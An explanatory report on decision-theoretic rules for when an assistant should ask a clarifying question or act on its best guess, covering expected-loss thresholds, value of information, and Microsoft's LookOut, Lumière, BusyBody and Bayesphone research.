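# Cost models for asking the user or acting on an uncertain interpretation

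## The choice between asking and acting

A cost model of clarification is a rule an assistant uses to choose between asking the user what a request means and acting on its best guess. A question takes the user's time and attention, and a wrong guess may cause a few seconds of annoyance or the loss of a file. The assistant assigns a number to each of these harms and chooses the option with the smaller one. Designers have tried such rules in calendar software, spoken dialogue systems and robots, and researchers now apply them to language-model agents, which use tools to take actions as well as writing text.

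*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the request "book a flight to London" to show how much a short instruction leaves out, including the budget, the departure time and the tolerance for layovers. For simplicity, this section assumes that the user wants either the cheapest flight, which leaves at six in the morning, or a more expensive one that leaves at ten. Each is an interpretation of the request, meaning one thing the user may have meant by it. From past bookings, the assistant gives the cheap flight a probability of 0.9 and the later one 0.1, and these probabilities make up its belief. If it books the six o'clock flight for a user who wanted the later one, it has acted on a misreading. The error cost is what the user then loses, including what it takes to correct the booking. The assistant could instead ask a clarifying question, such as "Cheapest, or a later departure?"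 The interruption cost is the attention, effort and delay that the question imposes on the user.

### The rule for two interpretations

Write p for the probability that the leading interpretation is right, L for the error cost and c for the interruption cost. Assume for the moment that the user always answers correctly. An assistant that acts at once loses nothing with probability p and loses L with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)L. An assistant that asks loses c for certain and then does the right thing. Asking is therefore the better choice when

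(1 − p)L > c

Suppose the probability p that the assistant's interpretation is correct is 0.9, and a question costs the user $1. If the airline charges $5 to change a booking, acting has an expected loss of $0.50, so the assistant should book. If the ticket costs $500 and is nonrefundable, the expected loss is $50, so the assistant should ask. Because p is the same in both cases, confidence alone can't determine whether the assistant should ask or act.

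Solving the inequality for p gives p < 1 − c/L. The right-hand side is the ask threshold, the point at which the best choice changes from acting to asking. With a $1 question it moves like this:

| Error cost L | Expected loss of acting at p = 0.9 | Ask when p is below | Choice at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.20 | 0.50 | act |
| $5 | $0.50 | 0.80 | act |
| $10 | $1.00 | 0.90 | either |
| $50 | $5.00 | 0.98 | ask |
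| $500 | $50.00 | 0.998 | ask |

Many systems use a cruder rule and ask whenever the assistant's confidence is below a fixed threshold, whatever the stakes. A threshold of 0.95 produces a needless question about the $5 ticket, while 0.85 lets the $500 booking through. The approach goes back to pattern recognition, where *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a program that classifies patterns and may decline doubtful cases. In the cost-based version, which *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* restates, the program abstains when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If all errors cost the same and all abstentions cost the same, this rule reduces to a fixed probability threshold. A confidence threshold is therefore right for an assistant whose mistakes are all equally bad, but few assistants are in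 that position. The threshold also has to change with the cost of a question. When Dong and colleagues tuned confidence thresholds on a guessing game, the best setting was 0.9 at the lowest question cost and 0.5 when questions cost ten times as much.

The threshold depends on the two costs only through their ratio, c/L, so any unit, such as dollars or minutes, works as long as both costs use it. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) measures costs in retries. For a robot arm that has failed at a task, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs a further 10, and a question to a person costs 3. If interruptions are measured in seconds and errors in benchmark points, the rule can't be applied without an exchange rate between them. Microsoft researchers converted interruptions to dollars by asking office workers how much they would pay to avoid one.

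So far both misreadings have cost the same. Often they don't, and then the likelier interpretation may not be the one to act on. Suppose the cheap ticket allows no refund, so that booking it wrongly costs $500, while the airline will swap the later ticket for $5. Booking the cheap flight still has an expected loss of $50. Booking the later one is wrong nine times in ten, but its expected loss is only 0.9 × $5 = $4.50. A user who charges $1 for a question should get the question. If the user is in a meeting and a question costs $10, the assistant should book the later flight, which it thinks the user probably doesn't want, because that mistake is cheap to undo. A confidence threshold has no way to produce this choice. (Doing nothing is a further option, and it brings in a second threshold, as in the LookOut calendar assistant of 1999.)

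### The value of information

Real requests have many interpretations, and an answer may rule out only some of them. The general rule is to compare the expected value of the best action after the answer with that of the best action now. The difference, before subtracting the cost of asking, is the value of information.

Dong and colleagues write it as follows. Let b(θ) be the probability that the assistant gives to interpretation θ, and let U(θ, a) be the utility of action a, a number for how good the result is if θ is what the user meant. The best the assistant can expect by acting now is

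V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

A question q may bring any of several answers y, and each would change the belief from b to a new belief b_y. The value of the question is then

VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The assistant works this out for every question it might put, subtracts c from each, and asks the best one if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts. With two interpretations and a reliable answer, V(b) is −(1 − p)L and the value after the answer is zero, so VoI is (1 − p)L and the earlier inequality comes back.

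With three interpretations, the choice of question starts to matter. Say the user wants the cheapest flight with probability 0.6, the fastest with 0.3 and one particular airline with 0.1, and any misreading costs $100. If the assistant acts now, it books the cheapest, and the expected loss is $40. Suppose it asks "Do you want the cheapest?" instead. A yes, which comes 60% of the time, removes all the loss. A no leaves the fastest flight at 0.75 and the airline at 0.25, so the expected loss is $25. Averaged over both answers, the expected loss falls from $40 to $10, so the question is worth $30. "Do you want a particular airline?" is worth only $10, because a no, which comes 90% of the time, leaves the cheapest flight only twice as likely as the fastest. An open question covering all three would be worth the full $40, though it may take more effort to answer, which would raise its c.

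Before costs, the value of information is never negative. The assistant could always ignore the answer and act as it had planned, and the expected value of that action is the same as before, because the updated beliefs, averaged over the possible answers, equal the present one. Picking the best action for each answer can only match or beat this. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove the result in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The proof assumes that the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule, that the same actions are available before and after the question, and that the question changes nothing except what the assistant knows. These conditions are easy to break in practice. If the last cheap seat sells while the user is typing a reply, for example, asking has done harm that the designer must count in c.

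The value of asking is zero, however, whenever every possible answer leads to the same action. Lecture slides on *Sequential Decisions* state as a basic theorem of expected utility that free evidence is strictly worth waiting for if it might change the decision. A question that can't change the decision is useless, even if it clears up a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the user is equally likely to prefer a window or an aisle seat, but only middle seats remain. Asking which they prefer yields one bit of information, the most that a question with two answers can yield, but is worth nothing. The question about the $500 ticket yields only about 0.47 bits, since the assistant was already 90% sure, but is worth $50.

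A method that picks questions by expected information gain, meaning the expected fall in uncertainty, would ask about the seat. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, where the only reward is less uncertainty. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests language-model agents on this distinction. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, sets each decision up as an optimization problem so that a solver can compute how much each missing fact could change the best plan. Some of the missing facts are controls that don't change the plan, and a good agent does not ask about them.

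The formula values one question at a time, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. For example, an expensive upgrade may make sense only for a user who has a meeting straight after landing and can also claim the fare back. Each question alone then scores zero, and an assistant that looks one step ahead asks neither. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues accept this limitation in their method because looking further ahead takes much more computation.

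Decision theorists studied this choice before software assistants existed. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) worked out when a decision-maker should pay for a sample before deciding, as a manufacturer might pay to inspect part of a batch before shipping it. Ronald Howard's "Information Value Theory" (1966) describes a construction company bidding for a contract that will go to the lowest bidder. Howard imagined a clairvoyant who could sell the company the lowest rival bid in advance. The most the company should pay is its expected profit with that information minus its expected profit without it. For an assistant, the user takes the place of the clairvoyant, and the interruption takes the place of the payment.

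People seem to follow something like the rule with each other, though loosely. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, gave 120 participants short scenes in which someone tells them to do something. In one, a friend asks for a pot from the cabinet, and the kitchen has one, two or three cabinets. Opening the wrong one does little harm. In other scenes a mistake did more harm, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated how likely they were to ask or to act on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher stakes made them less likely to act and more likely to ask, but the rating for asking rose by only about 4.5 points. It rose by about 20 points when the number of possible actions went from one to two, and did not rise further when the number went from two to three. This would be expected if people ask as soon as there is any real doubt. But the same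 participants grew steadily more reluctant to act as the options multiplied, which suggests that they did not simply ignore the degree of uncertainty.

### Answers that mislead

Users misunderstand questions, answer in a hurry, or do not yet know what they want. Suppose the answer points to the wrong interpretation with probability e, whichever interpretation is right, and the assistant follows it. Asking then costs c plus an expected loss of eL, and the rule becomes: ask when

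(1 − p)L > c + eL

For the $500 ticket with e = 0.05, the left side is $50 and the right side is $26, so the assistant should still ask, but the net benefit of asking has fallen from $49 to $24. At e = 0.1, the right side is $51 and the assistant should book without asking. A larger L would not change this, because L multiplies the error rates on both sides, and the user's answers are now wrong as often as the assistant's own guess.

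*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a version of this rule for an assistant that remembers its user's preferences. When a new statement contradicts the memory, the user may have changed their mind, or an attacker may have planted the text in a document. With the error cost set to 1, the assistant should ask whenever its chance of error without asking exceeds the question's cost plus the answer's error rate, which is the inequality above divided by L. The paper acknowledges that the theorem takes the answer's accuracy as given and is not evidence of how accurate real users are.

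An unhelpful answer does less harm than a wrong one, because the assistant loses only the cost of asking. Pathak and Krishna model both. Their simulated person names the true cause of the robot's failure 80% of the time, gives a useless reply ("hard to say from here") 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Under their costs, if answers were perfect, the robot should ask when the probability that its diagnosis is right is below 0.70. With these answers, the threshold drops to about 0.59. A robot whose diagnoses are right 40% of the time has an expected cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks, so it should ask. At 80% the figures are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. Raising the cost of a question from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold to 0.24, and at a cost of 10 the robot should never ask. The vision-language models they tested, which take images and text as input, asked about as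 often when a question cost four times as much.

Chow's rule gives abstaining a fixed cost, but the expected cost of asking a person also depends on how likely they are to be wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, gives the condition for handing a case to a fallible expert: the model's expected loss must exceed the expert's expected loss plus the cost of the query. The model should therefore hand over cases where the expert is likely to do better, which may not be the cases where the model is least certain. For example, if a user has no idea which part of London they want to stay in, asking them is unlikely to help, however unsure the assistant is.

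### What the designer has to estimate

The choice between asking and acting is easy to calculate once the numbers exist. Dong and colleagues say the calculation must include the ambiguity of the request (the belief, in this report's terms), the risk of the task (the error cost) and the load on the user (the interruption cost).

The belief has to describe the assistant's own chance of being right. Pathak and Krishna illustrate this with a robot. A simple classifier can identify the cause of a failed grasp from the arm's force readings 99% of the time, but a model that gets the cause wrong from the camera images should still ask. They also found that their models' stated confidence was almost useless for predicting whether a diagnosis was correct, and they recommend using accuracy measured on past cases instead. The models lacked calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence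 and the share of cases in which the assistant is right. An assistant that reports 0.99 confidence when it is right 90% of the time will compute an expected loss of $0.50 on a $50 mistake and skip a $1 question, when the true expected loss is $5.

The interruption cost is usually the least precise of the three estimates. Dong and colleagues charge a fixed amount per question and call modelling mental effort accurately an open research challenge. Under a fixed charge, the fifth question counts the same as the first, which can hardly be right. But a rough estimate is often enough, because precision matters only near the threshold. With p at 0.9, any interruption cost between $0.50 and $50 leads to acting on the $5 ticket and asking about the $500 one.

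Experimenters tend to choose the error cost themselves. Pathak and Krishna set their robot's cost for a wrong repair at 10, and in Dong and colleagues' guessing games a correct medical diagnosis earns ten times as much reward as a correct animal. The designer of a working assistant has to estimate the error cost for each kind of action before the assistant acts. Much of that cost depends on reversibility, meaning how fully and easily someone can undo the effect. The estimate should also include how long a mistake goes unnoticed, since a user may notice the wrong flight in their calendar within a minute or discover it only at the airport.

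## The LookOut calendar assistant and its two thresholds

The flight assistant had an instruction, so it could only book or ask. An assistant that offers help before anyone requests it can also do nothing. LookOut, which Microsoft's research division built in the late 1990s, chose among all three options. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) uses LookOut to show how two probability thresholds follow from six judgments about what is good for the user.

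LookOut ran on top of Microsoft Outlook, an email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Besides single words, it used phrases such as "let's meet", the sender's place in the organization, and the number of recipients, as Horvitz describes in *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, a patent filed in April 1999. "How about lunch on Thursday?" would get a high probability, and "Good luck, Bob, on your new venture" a low one.

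When the probability was high, LookOut worked out the date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save. In a middle range it asked first, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that spoke the question and listened for "sure" or "go away". When the probability was low it did nothing, but the user could still start it by clicking an icon.

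Since the user had to save the appointment, a wrong guess did little lasting harm. The main harm was the attention needed to close an unwanted window. A needless question also takes up attention, so the two harms are easy to compare.

### Six utilities and two thresholds

G is the case in which the user wants to schedule something, ¬G is the case in which they don't, and p is the probability of G. The assistant can act (A), ask (D, for dialogue) or take no action (¬A). Horvitz gives each of the six combinations of option and case a utility between 0 and 1. The table shows illustrative utilities and the expected utility of each option at three values of p.

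| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not | Expected utility at p = 0.3 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 | **0.82** | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Ask | u(D,G) = 0.8 | u(D,¬G) = 0.7 | 0.73 | **0.76** | 0.79 |
| Act | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | **0.90** |

The expected utility of acting, for example, is

p · u(A,G) + (1 − p) · u(A,¬G)

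This is a straight line when plotted against p, and so are the other two. Doing nothing is best when p is near 0, and acting is best when p is near 1. Asking is second best at both ends, because a needless question usually annoys the user less than a needless appointment, and a question before a welcome appointment causes only a small delay. The thresholds are the values of p where the lines cross.

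Asking is better than doing nothing when

p · [u(D,G) − u(¬A,G)] > (1 − p) · [u(¬A,¬G) − u(D,¬G)]

The first bracket is what a user who wants to schedule gains from the question; call it g. The second is what a needless question costs; call it n. Solving for p gives the threshold between inaction and dialogue:

lower threshold = n / (n + g)

The same steps for asking and acting give the threshold between dialogue and action:

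upper threshold = m / (m + d)

Here m is u(D,¬G) − u(A,¬G), how much worse an unwanted action is than an unwanted question, and d is u(A,G) − u(D,G), how much worse a question is than the action when the user wants the action. With the values in the table, n is 0.3 and g is 0.4, so the lower threshold is 0.43. Since m is 0.7 and d is 0.2, the upper threshold is 0.78. LookOut would do nothing below 0.43, ask between the two thresholds and act above 0.78.

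If the assistant could not ask, it would need only one threshold, 0.625 with these values. Asking therefore replaces silence between 0.43 and 0.625 and replaces action between 0.625 and 0.78. Questions in the lower range offer help the user would not otherwise receive, and those in the upper range can prevent unwanted appointments.

Suppose asking a question loses c whether or not the user wants to schedule, an unwanted action loses L, and a missed chance to help loses M. The assistant should then ask when p lies between c/M and 1 − c/L. The ask threshold from the flight example is a special case of the upper limit. The lower limit exists because the assistant can now also stay silent, and it rises as c increases or M decreases.

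### How the situation moves the thresholds

The utilities depend on the user's situation. In Horvitz's examples, an unwanted action is worse for a user deep in another task, a needless appointment window covers less of a large screen, and a user in a hurry loses more if the assistant fails to help. In the table, lowering the value of inaction for the hurried user from 0.4 to 0.2 moves the lower threshold from 0.43 to 0.33, so LookOut would offer help at a lower probability that the user wants it.

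Suppose instead that the user is concentrating, and the utility of an unwanted question drops from 0.7 to 0.5. The lower threshold rises to 0.56 and the upper one falls to 0.71, so the range in which asking is best shrinks. If that utility fell below a third, asking would never be the best choice.

The upper threshold falls because the example lowered the utility of questions but not that of unwanted actions. As a result, the assistant acts without asking at lower probabilities when the user is busy, which seems odd. A concentrating user probably minds an unwanted window more too. If the utility of an unwanted action also falls by 0.2, the upper threshold returns to 0.78 while the lower one stays at 0.56. (The new value, −0.2, is outside Horvitz's scale, but rescaling all six utilities would not move the thresholds.) A designer who adjusts for attention therefore has to adjust the utilities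 of both questions and unwanted actions. LookOut's designers also tried to make needless questions less disruptive. If the user ignored a question, the character waited for a time that depended on the inferred probability, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

### Who sets the numbers

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could replace these with their own, and the system would recompute its two thresholds, or they could set the thresholds directly. Horvitz's patent gives an example of the second option with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, where the system asks the user about a message with a probability of 0.6. It suggests that a user who dislikes mistaken actions might raise the upper threshold to 0.9, while one who has come to trust the system might choose 0.7.

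Horvitz remarks that a threshold set this way implies a utility model, even if nobody has written one down. In the formula, an upper threshold of 0.9 means that m is nine times d. If answering a question about a welcome appointment takes the user five seconds, an unwanted appointment must be worse than an unwanted question by the equivalent of 45 seconds. That seems high for a window the user can close. A threshold of 0.7 implies about 12 seconds, which is easier to believe. Someone who chooses 0.9 may be allowing for something else, such as a suspicion that the classifier's probabilities are too high.

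LookOut's initial probabilities may have been too high, because half of the initial training messages were about scheduling, and most people's inboxes probably contain a much smaller share. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of scheduling and other messages gives a message a probability of 0.8, which is correct for that mix. If only one in ten messages in the user's real inbox leads to scheduling, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.31. With the thresholds from the table, LookOut would create an appointment when it should have done nothing. Continued training could reduce this error, since LookOut kept watching which messages the user scheduled from and could retrain on them. Horvitz does not report how well the probabilities matched what users did, before or after retraining.

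Horvitz does not give the default utilities or explain how to set them. He also reports no accuracy figure for the classifier and no experiment comparing people using the two thresholds with people using a simpler rule or no automation. The derivation is sound whatever the numbers are, but the paper gives no evidence that LookOut's numbers were good or that its users were better off.

### When to step in, and how much to do

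The user measurements that Horvitz does report concern timing. An offer that arrives while the user is still reading is a distraction, and one that arrives too late saves little work. Horvitz's group recorded how long several people looked at a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. Waits were longer for longer messages, following an S-shaped curve that flattened out for very short and very long messages. Horvitz plots a sample from one user, whose waits range over a scale of ten seconds.

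LookOut used a default timing model based on these studies. It could also fit a model to an individual user's habits, or wait a fixed time that the user chose. A related patent, *Waiting prior to engaging in action for enhancement of automated service*, adds a minimum and a maximum delay and suggests counting only the new part of a message towards its length, not the earlier thread quoted below it. Horvitz notes that the designer can build the timing into the utilities, so that they change as the user reads, or keep it separate and delay the service until the user is likely to be ready. Message length is a crude guide to attention, and Microsoft researchers later tried to measure attention more directly.

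The probability p covers only whether the user wants to schedule something, so it can be high even when the time of the meeting is unclear. LookOut handled this second uncertainty largely by following one of Horvitz's design principles, which is to do less but do it correctly. If the message contained no clear date and time, LookOut opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. *Systems and methods for directing automated services for messaging and scheduling*, another LookOut patent, gives the example of a message that is clearly about Thursday but not about any particular hour. The program should then show all of Thursday, because the user would have to undo a wrong guess at the hour. Showing the day saves the user most of the navigation and is one of several alternatives to asking.

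### What reached the Office Assistant

LookOut remained a research system, but an earlier Microsoft project, Lumière, led to a very widely used product, the Office Assistant in Office 97, whose default character was the paperclip known as Clippy. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an attempt to use probability and utility to decide what help a software user needs. The project began in 1993 and produced a prototype for Excel.

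The researchers first had Excel experts do the assistant's job. The experts sat in a separate room, watched volunteers' screens and typed advice, which the volunteers believed came from an experimental help system. The experts were often unsure what the volunteers were trying to do. When they gave bad advice, the volunteers took it seriously and tried out the features it mentioned. The experts saw this as a sign that they had guessed right, and sent more of the same advice. An unwanted offer can therefore waste much more time than the few seconds it takes to read. It can also make the user's behavior less reliable evidence for the next decision, because that behavior no longer reflects only the user's own goal.

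The Excel prototype monitored the user's actions for signs of trouble, such as a search through several menus followed by a pause. From these it computed how likely the user was to need each kind of help and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. When the probability that the user wanted help passed a threshold, a small window appeared with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the same offer did not return until the likely topics changed. The window had a slider for moving the threshold, which, Horvitz recalls in *Lumiere Project*, let the user choose "bother me less" or "bother me more". The team also experimented with setting thresholds by cost-benefit analysis and with using the value of information to decide when to ask users about their goals.

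Only part of this reached Office 97, as Horvitz and colleagues explain:

| Part of the reasoning | Excel prototype | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What help the user needs | probabilities over about 40 problems | broader but shallower models, with up to thousands of goals per program |
| Evidence | patterns of actions over time, combined with the words of a query | a few recent actions, with words analyzed separately |
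| The user's expertise | a stored profile | not considered |
| When to offer help unasked | when the probability of wanting help passes a threshold the user sets | no use of this probability or of expected utility |

The Bayesian models, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, were used only when the user asked the Assistant for help. Salon (1997) reported Horvitz's explanation that the Assistant guessed what a question was about from probabilities attached to keywords. The Office team added a fairly simple set of rules to determine when the character should offer a tip unprompted. Horvitz writes that the researchers worried that these tips would distract users, and hoped that later versions would adopt their own method.

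The Assistant's best-known rule offered help with writing a letter when a user typed "Dear", a name and the return key in a new Word document. The user was nearly always writing a letter, but the p in Horvitz's thresholds is the probability that the user wants the service, and most people who have just begun a letter can continue without help. Unlike Lumière, the rule did not separate the probability that the user was writing a letter from the probability that they wanted help. The help was also not very useful. In the Clippy chapter of *Hardcore Software*, a memoir of the Office team's work, Steven Sinofsky calls the prompt "really the mistake" and recalls that accepting the offer opened an extremely complicated series of options, most of which people never used.

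Sinofsky does not accept that more of the researchers' technology would have saved the feature. He writes that deciding when the Assistant should appear was the hardest part, and that the artificial intelligence approach "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many possible decisions. Horvitz and Sinofsky agree that the Assistant's timing was a problem, but neither reports a test comparing the shipped rules with a threshold on the probability that the user wants help. Clippy's unpopularity is therefore weak evidence against cost-based thresholds and no evidence that they would have worked. Microsoft (2001) announced that the Assistant would be off by default in Office XP, four years after its debut.

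## Microsoft's office studies and the price of an interruption

LookOut's utilities had no unit, and it used the length of a message as its guide to the user's attention. Over the next few years, Horvitz's group at Microsoft Research worked on both weaknesses by pricing interruptions in dollars and training models to predict the price at any given moment. Most of the interruptions they studied were phone calls and message alerts. One of their systems, Bayesphone, also applied the prices to its own questions and asked one only when the answer was worth more than the interruption cost.

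### From a moment at work to a price

The prices are based on willingness to pay, the sum a person says they would pay to avoid an outcome. Decision analysts had already used this measure in medicine. *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (Horvitz and Apacible, 2003) reported that users were comfortable putting a dollar value on each combination of an interruption and a situation. An earlier system from the group, the Notification Platform, distinguished about fifteen situations, including concentrating alone, talking in the office, driving and sleeping.

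A program can't be certain which situation the user is in, so it weights each price by a probability. The result is the expected cost of interruption:

ECI = Σ p(S | E) · C(D, S)

D is the kind of interruption, S is a situation the user may be in, E is what the program has observed, and C(D, S) is what the user would pay to avoid interruption D in situation S. Suppose a user would pay $2 to avoid a pop-up alert at a high-cost moment, $0.50 at a medium one and $0.10 at a low one. If the program assigns these moments probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the alert's expected cost is $1.00 + $0.15 + $0.02 = $1.17. If the user then stops writing and starts browsing, and the probabilities change to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected cost falls to $0.41. The program should therefore hold a message worth $1 to the user in the first case and show it in the second.

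The price also depends on how the interruption arrives. In an example that Horvitz and Apacible plot, a phone call costs the most, followed by a pager. A small alert with a chime costs more than a full-sized silent one, so sound matters more than size here. An assistant can therefore reduce the cost of a question by showing it without a sound.

The group built the Interruption Workbench to learn the probabilities from data. A camera behind the user recorded the screen and part of the office, while software logged typing, mouse movements, the program in use, calendar entries, nearby conversation and whether the user was facing the screen. The user later watched the video, marked each point where the cost of interrupting them changed between low, medium and high, and set a dollar price for each level and each kind of interruption. The tool cut the recording into two-second periods, matched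 the cost level in each period with the logged evidence, and built a model to predict the level from that evidence.

Three people supplied five hours of recordings each. Horvitz and Apacible report individual models for two of them:

| Evidence available to the model | Subject 1 | Subject 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the commonest level) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Calendar only | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Sound, camera and calendar | 0.57 | 0.58 |
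| Computer activity only | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Everything | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The figures are the share of test periods in which the model predicted the right level. Computer activity accounts for most of the improvement over guessing. The other sources can partly replace each other. Ross's *How Much is Your Time Worth?* describes related experiments in which models used cameras or microphones only when they had no access to the calendar. A user who hides the calendar for privacy may therefore end up with a program that needs a camera or microphone.

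The accuracy figures are probably too high for everyday use. Subject 1's label changed 202 times over 9,384 periods, or about once every 93 seconds. The researchers picked the test periods at random, so for nearly every one, the training data included periods from a few seconds earlier or later with the same label and almost the same evidence. Predicting labels for a whole new day would be harder. Subject 2's label changed about every 17 seconds, so the price could be out of date before the user had finished reading a question.

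The models also transferred badly between people. Subject 1's model was right 28% of the time on Subject 2, and Subject 2's model was right 32% of the time on Subject 1. Always guessing the most common level would have done better in both cases. A model trained on all three people reached 55% and 66%, but its training data included recordings of the people it was predicting, so a new user still had to do some labelling. The formula multiplies probabilities by dollars, so it depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, not just on the models' accuracy. Horvitz and Apacible do not report calibration.

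### BusyBody and the cost of training questions

Because few office workers would watch five hours of video of themselves, *BusyBody* (Horvitz, Koch and Apacible, 2004) replaced the video with a small window that popped up at random times, with the sound of a harp, and offered two buttons, "Busy" and "Not Busy". An early version had three levels, but participants found two easier. If the user was at the computer or in conversation and did not answer within a minute, the program recorded them as busy.

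One user in the study priced an interruption at $1 when busy and at nothing when free. With those prices, the expected cost in dollars equals the probability of being busy, so a probability of 0.7 gives a cost of $0.70. Instead of asking users to name prices, an application built on BusyBody could give them a slider to set the expected cost above which it held messages back.

Four people at Microsoft used BusyBody for several weeks and supplied between 470 and 2,365 labels each. The models' accuracy was 0.87 and 0.85 for two participants and 0.71 and 0.70 for the other two. It is hard to tell how much the models had learned because Horvitz and colleagues give no baseline, and always predicting "busy" would be 70% accurate for someone who is busy 70% of the time.

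The pop-up questions were themselves interruptions, and the participants found them somewhat annoying. In *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, Kapoor and Horvitz (2008) used a cost rule to decide when one was worth asking. They analyzed data from 37 Microsoft employees who had used one of four versions of BusyBody for two weeks. The researchers set the prices themselves. Treating a busy user as available cost $2, and treating an available user as busy cost $1. Asking a question cost $2 if the user was busy and $1 if not.

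At these prices, a question always costs more than it saves on the immediate decision. If the user is busy with probability p, guessing "free" has an expected loss of $2p and guessing "busy" has one of $(1 − p). The expected loss of the better guess is highest when p is one third, at $0.67, while a question costs at least $1. Asking can be worthwhile only because the answer improves later predictions, so Kapoor and Horvitz estimated the answer's value over a half-hour stretch of activity.

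| When the program asked | Questions per day | Answered "Busy" | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 21.4 | 73% | 66% | 7.4 |
| When its prediction was uncertain | 19.7 | 64% | 63% | 6.4 |
| When the value exceeded the cost | 16.2 | 63% | 71% | 6.2 |
| The same, but also setting aside and recalling old answers | 4.7 | 47% | 70% | 4.9 |

The version that asked the fewest questions could set aside answers that no longer fitted the user's situation and bring them back when they became relevant again. It asked an average of 36 questions in the first week and almost none in the second. The simpler cost rule did not ask significantly fewer questions than the random version, so most of the reduction seems to come from better use of old answers. Each group had only nine or ten people. Everyone also received two random test questions an hour, which probably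 raised the annoyance scores in every group.

None of the versions predicted very well. In the group questioned at random, people answered "Busy" 73% of the time, so always guessing "busy" should have been right more often than the trained model, which was right 66% of the time, including the first days, when it had few answers to learn from. Even so, 22 of the 36 people who completed a survey thought the training would be worth the effort if it led to a system that reduced interruptions. Two thirds of them wanted the questions to stop after a short training period.

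### Bayesphone and the question before a meeting

*Bayesphone* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2005) describes a phone program that decides whether an incoming call should ring or go to voicemail. A ringing phone does more harm in a meeting than at a desk, but the user may not attend every meeting on their calendar. The program could ask the user which meetings they will attend.

The program used two models trained on 559 of a user's past appointments. One estimated the probability that the user would attend a meeting and was right on 92% of 100 test appointments. The other predicted whether a call during the meeting would have a low, medium or high cost and was right on 81%. The user set a dollar price for each cost level. The user also set a dollar price for sending a call to voicemail for each group of callers, such as managers or close friends.

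Let a be the probability of attending, m the expected cost of a ringing phone in the meeting, and b the cost of a ringing phone if the user stays away. Then

ECI = a·m + (1 − a)·b

A call rings if deferring it would cost more than the ECI. Suppose that, for an hour-long meeting, a is 0.6, m is $6 and b is $1. The user expects two calls an hour, and each costs $3 to defer. The ECI is 0.6 × $6 + 0.4 × $1 = $4, which is more than $3, so without further information both calls should go to voicemail.

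| What the program knows | Cost if a call rings | Best choice | Cost of two calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 60% probability | $4 expected | defer both | $6 |
| The user will attend | $6 | defer both | $6 |
| The user will not attend | $1 | let both ring | $2 |

If the program asks, the cost will be $6 with probability 0.6 and $2 with probability 0.4, an average of $4.40 before counting the question itself. The answer is therefore worth $1.60. If the question costs the user $1, the program should ask, which saves $0.60 on average. If it costs $2, the program should defer both calls without asking.

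Bayesphone's general formula is the value of information with the cost of the question already subtracted:

EVI = K(now) − [a · K(attending) + (1 − a) · K(not attending)] − c

K is the expected cost of handling all the calls during the meeting, and c is the interruption cost of the question. In the example, a $1 question is worth asking when the probability of attending is between about 0.17 and 0.75. Below that range the system should let the phone ring without asking, and above it the system should send calls to voicemail without asking. A $2 question is worth asking only between 0.33 and 0.50.

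The value of the answer also depends on how many calls are likely and who makes them. With one call an hour instead of two, the answer is worth only $0.80, so even a $1 question is too expensive. A call that costs $10 to defer should ring whether or not the user is in the meeting, and one that costs $0.50 should be deferred either way, so neither adds to the value of asking. Bayesphone used a log to estimate the number of calls from each group of callers, separately for mornings, afternoons, evenings and nights, and for weekdays and weekends.

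The cost of asking is the expected cost of interrupting the user just before the meeting. This is a sensible time to ask, because in the example the same question during the meeting would cost $6, far more than the answer could save. Phones of the time were too slow to work out the best policy for each coming meeting, so a desktop computer did this and sent the phone a list of meetings to ask about. The phone showed its best guess, which the user could confirm or change.

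If nobody replied within three minutes, the phone used the policy for an unanswered question, so a silent user caused little delay. But the formula assumes that the user answers. If a question costs $1 whether or not the user replies, and a reply is worth $1.60, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of a reply is above 62.5%.

Two members of the research team used Bayesphone for four months and said it worked well overall. Horvitz and colleagues had not formally tested users' satisfaction with its decisions, and they do not report how often the phone asked its question or how often an answer changed what happened to a call. Since the attendance model was right 92% of the time, many of its probabilities were presumably close to 0 or 1, where asking is rarely worth the interruption.

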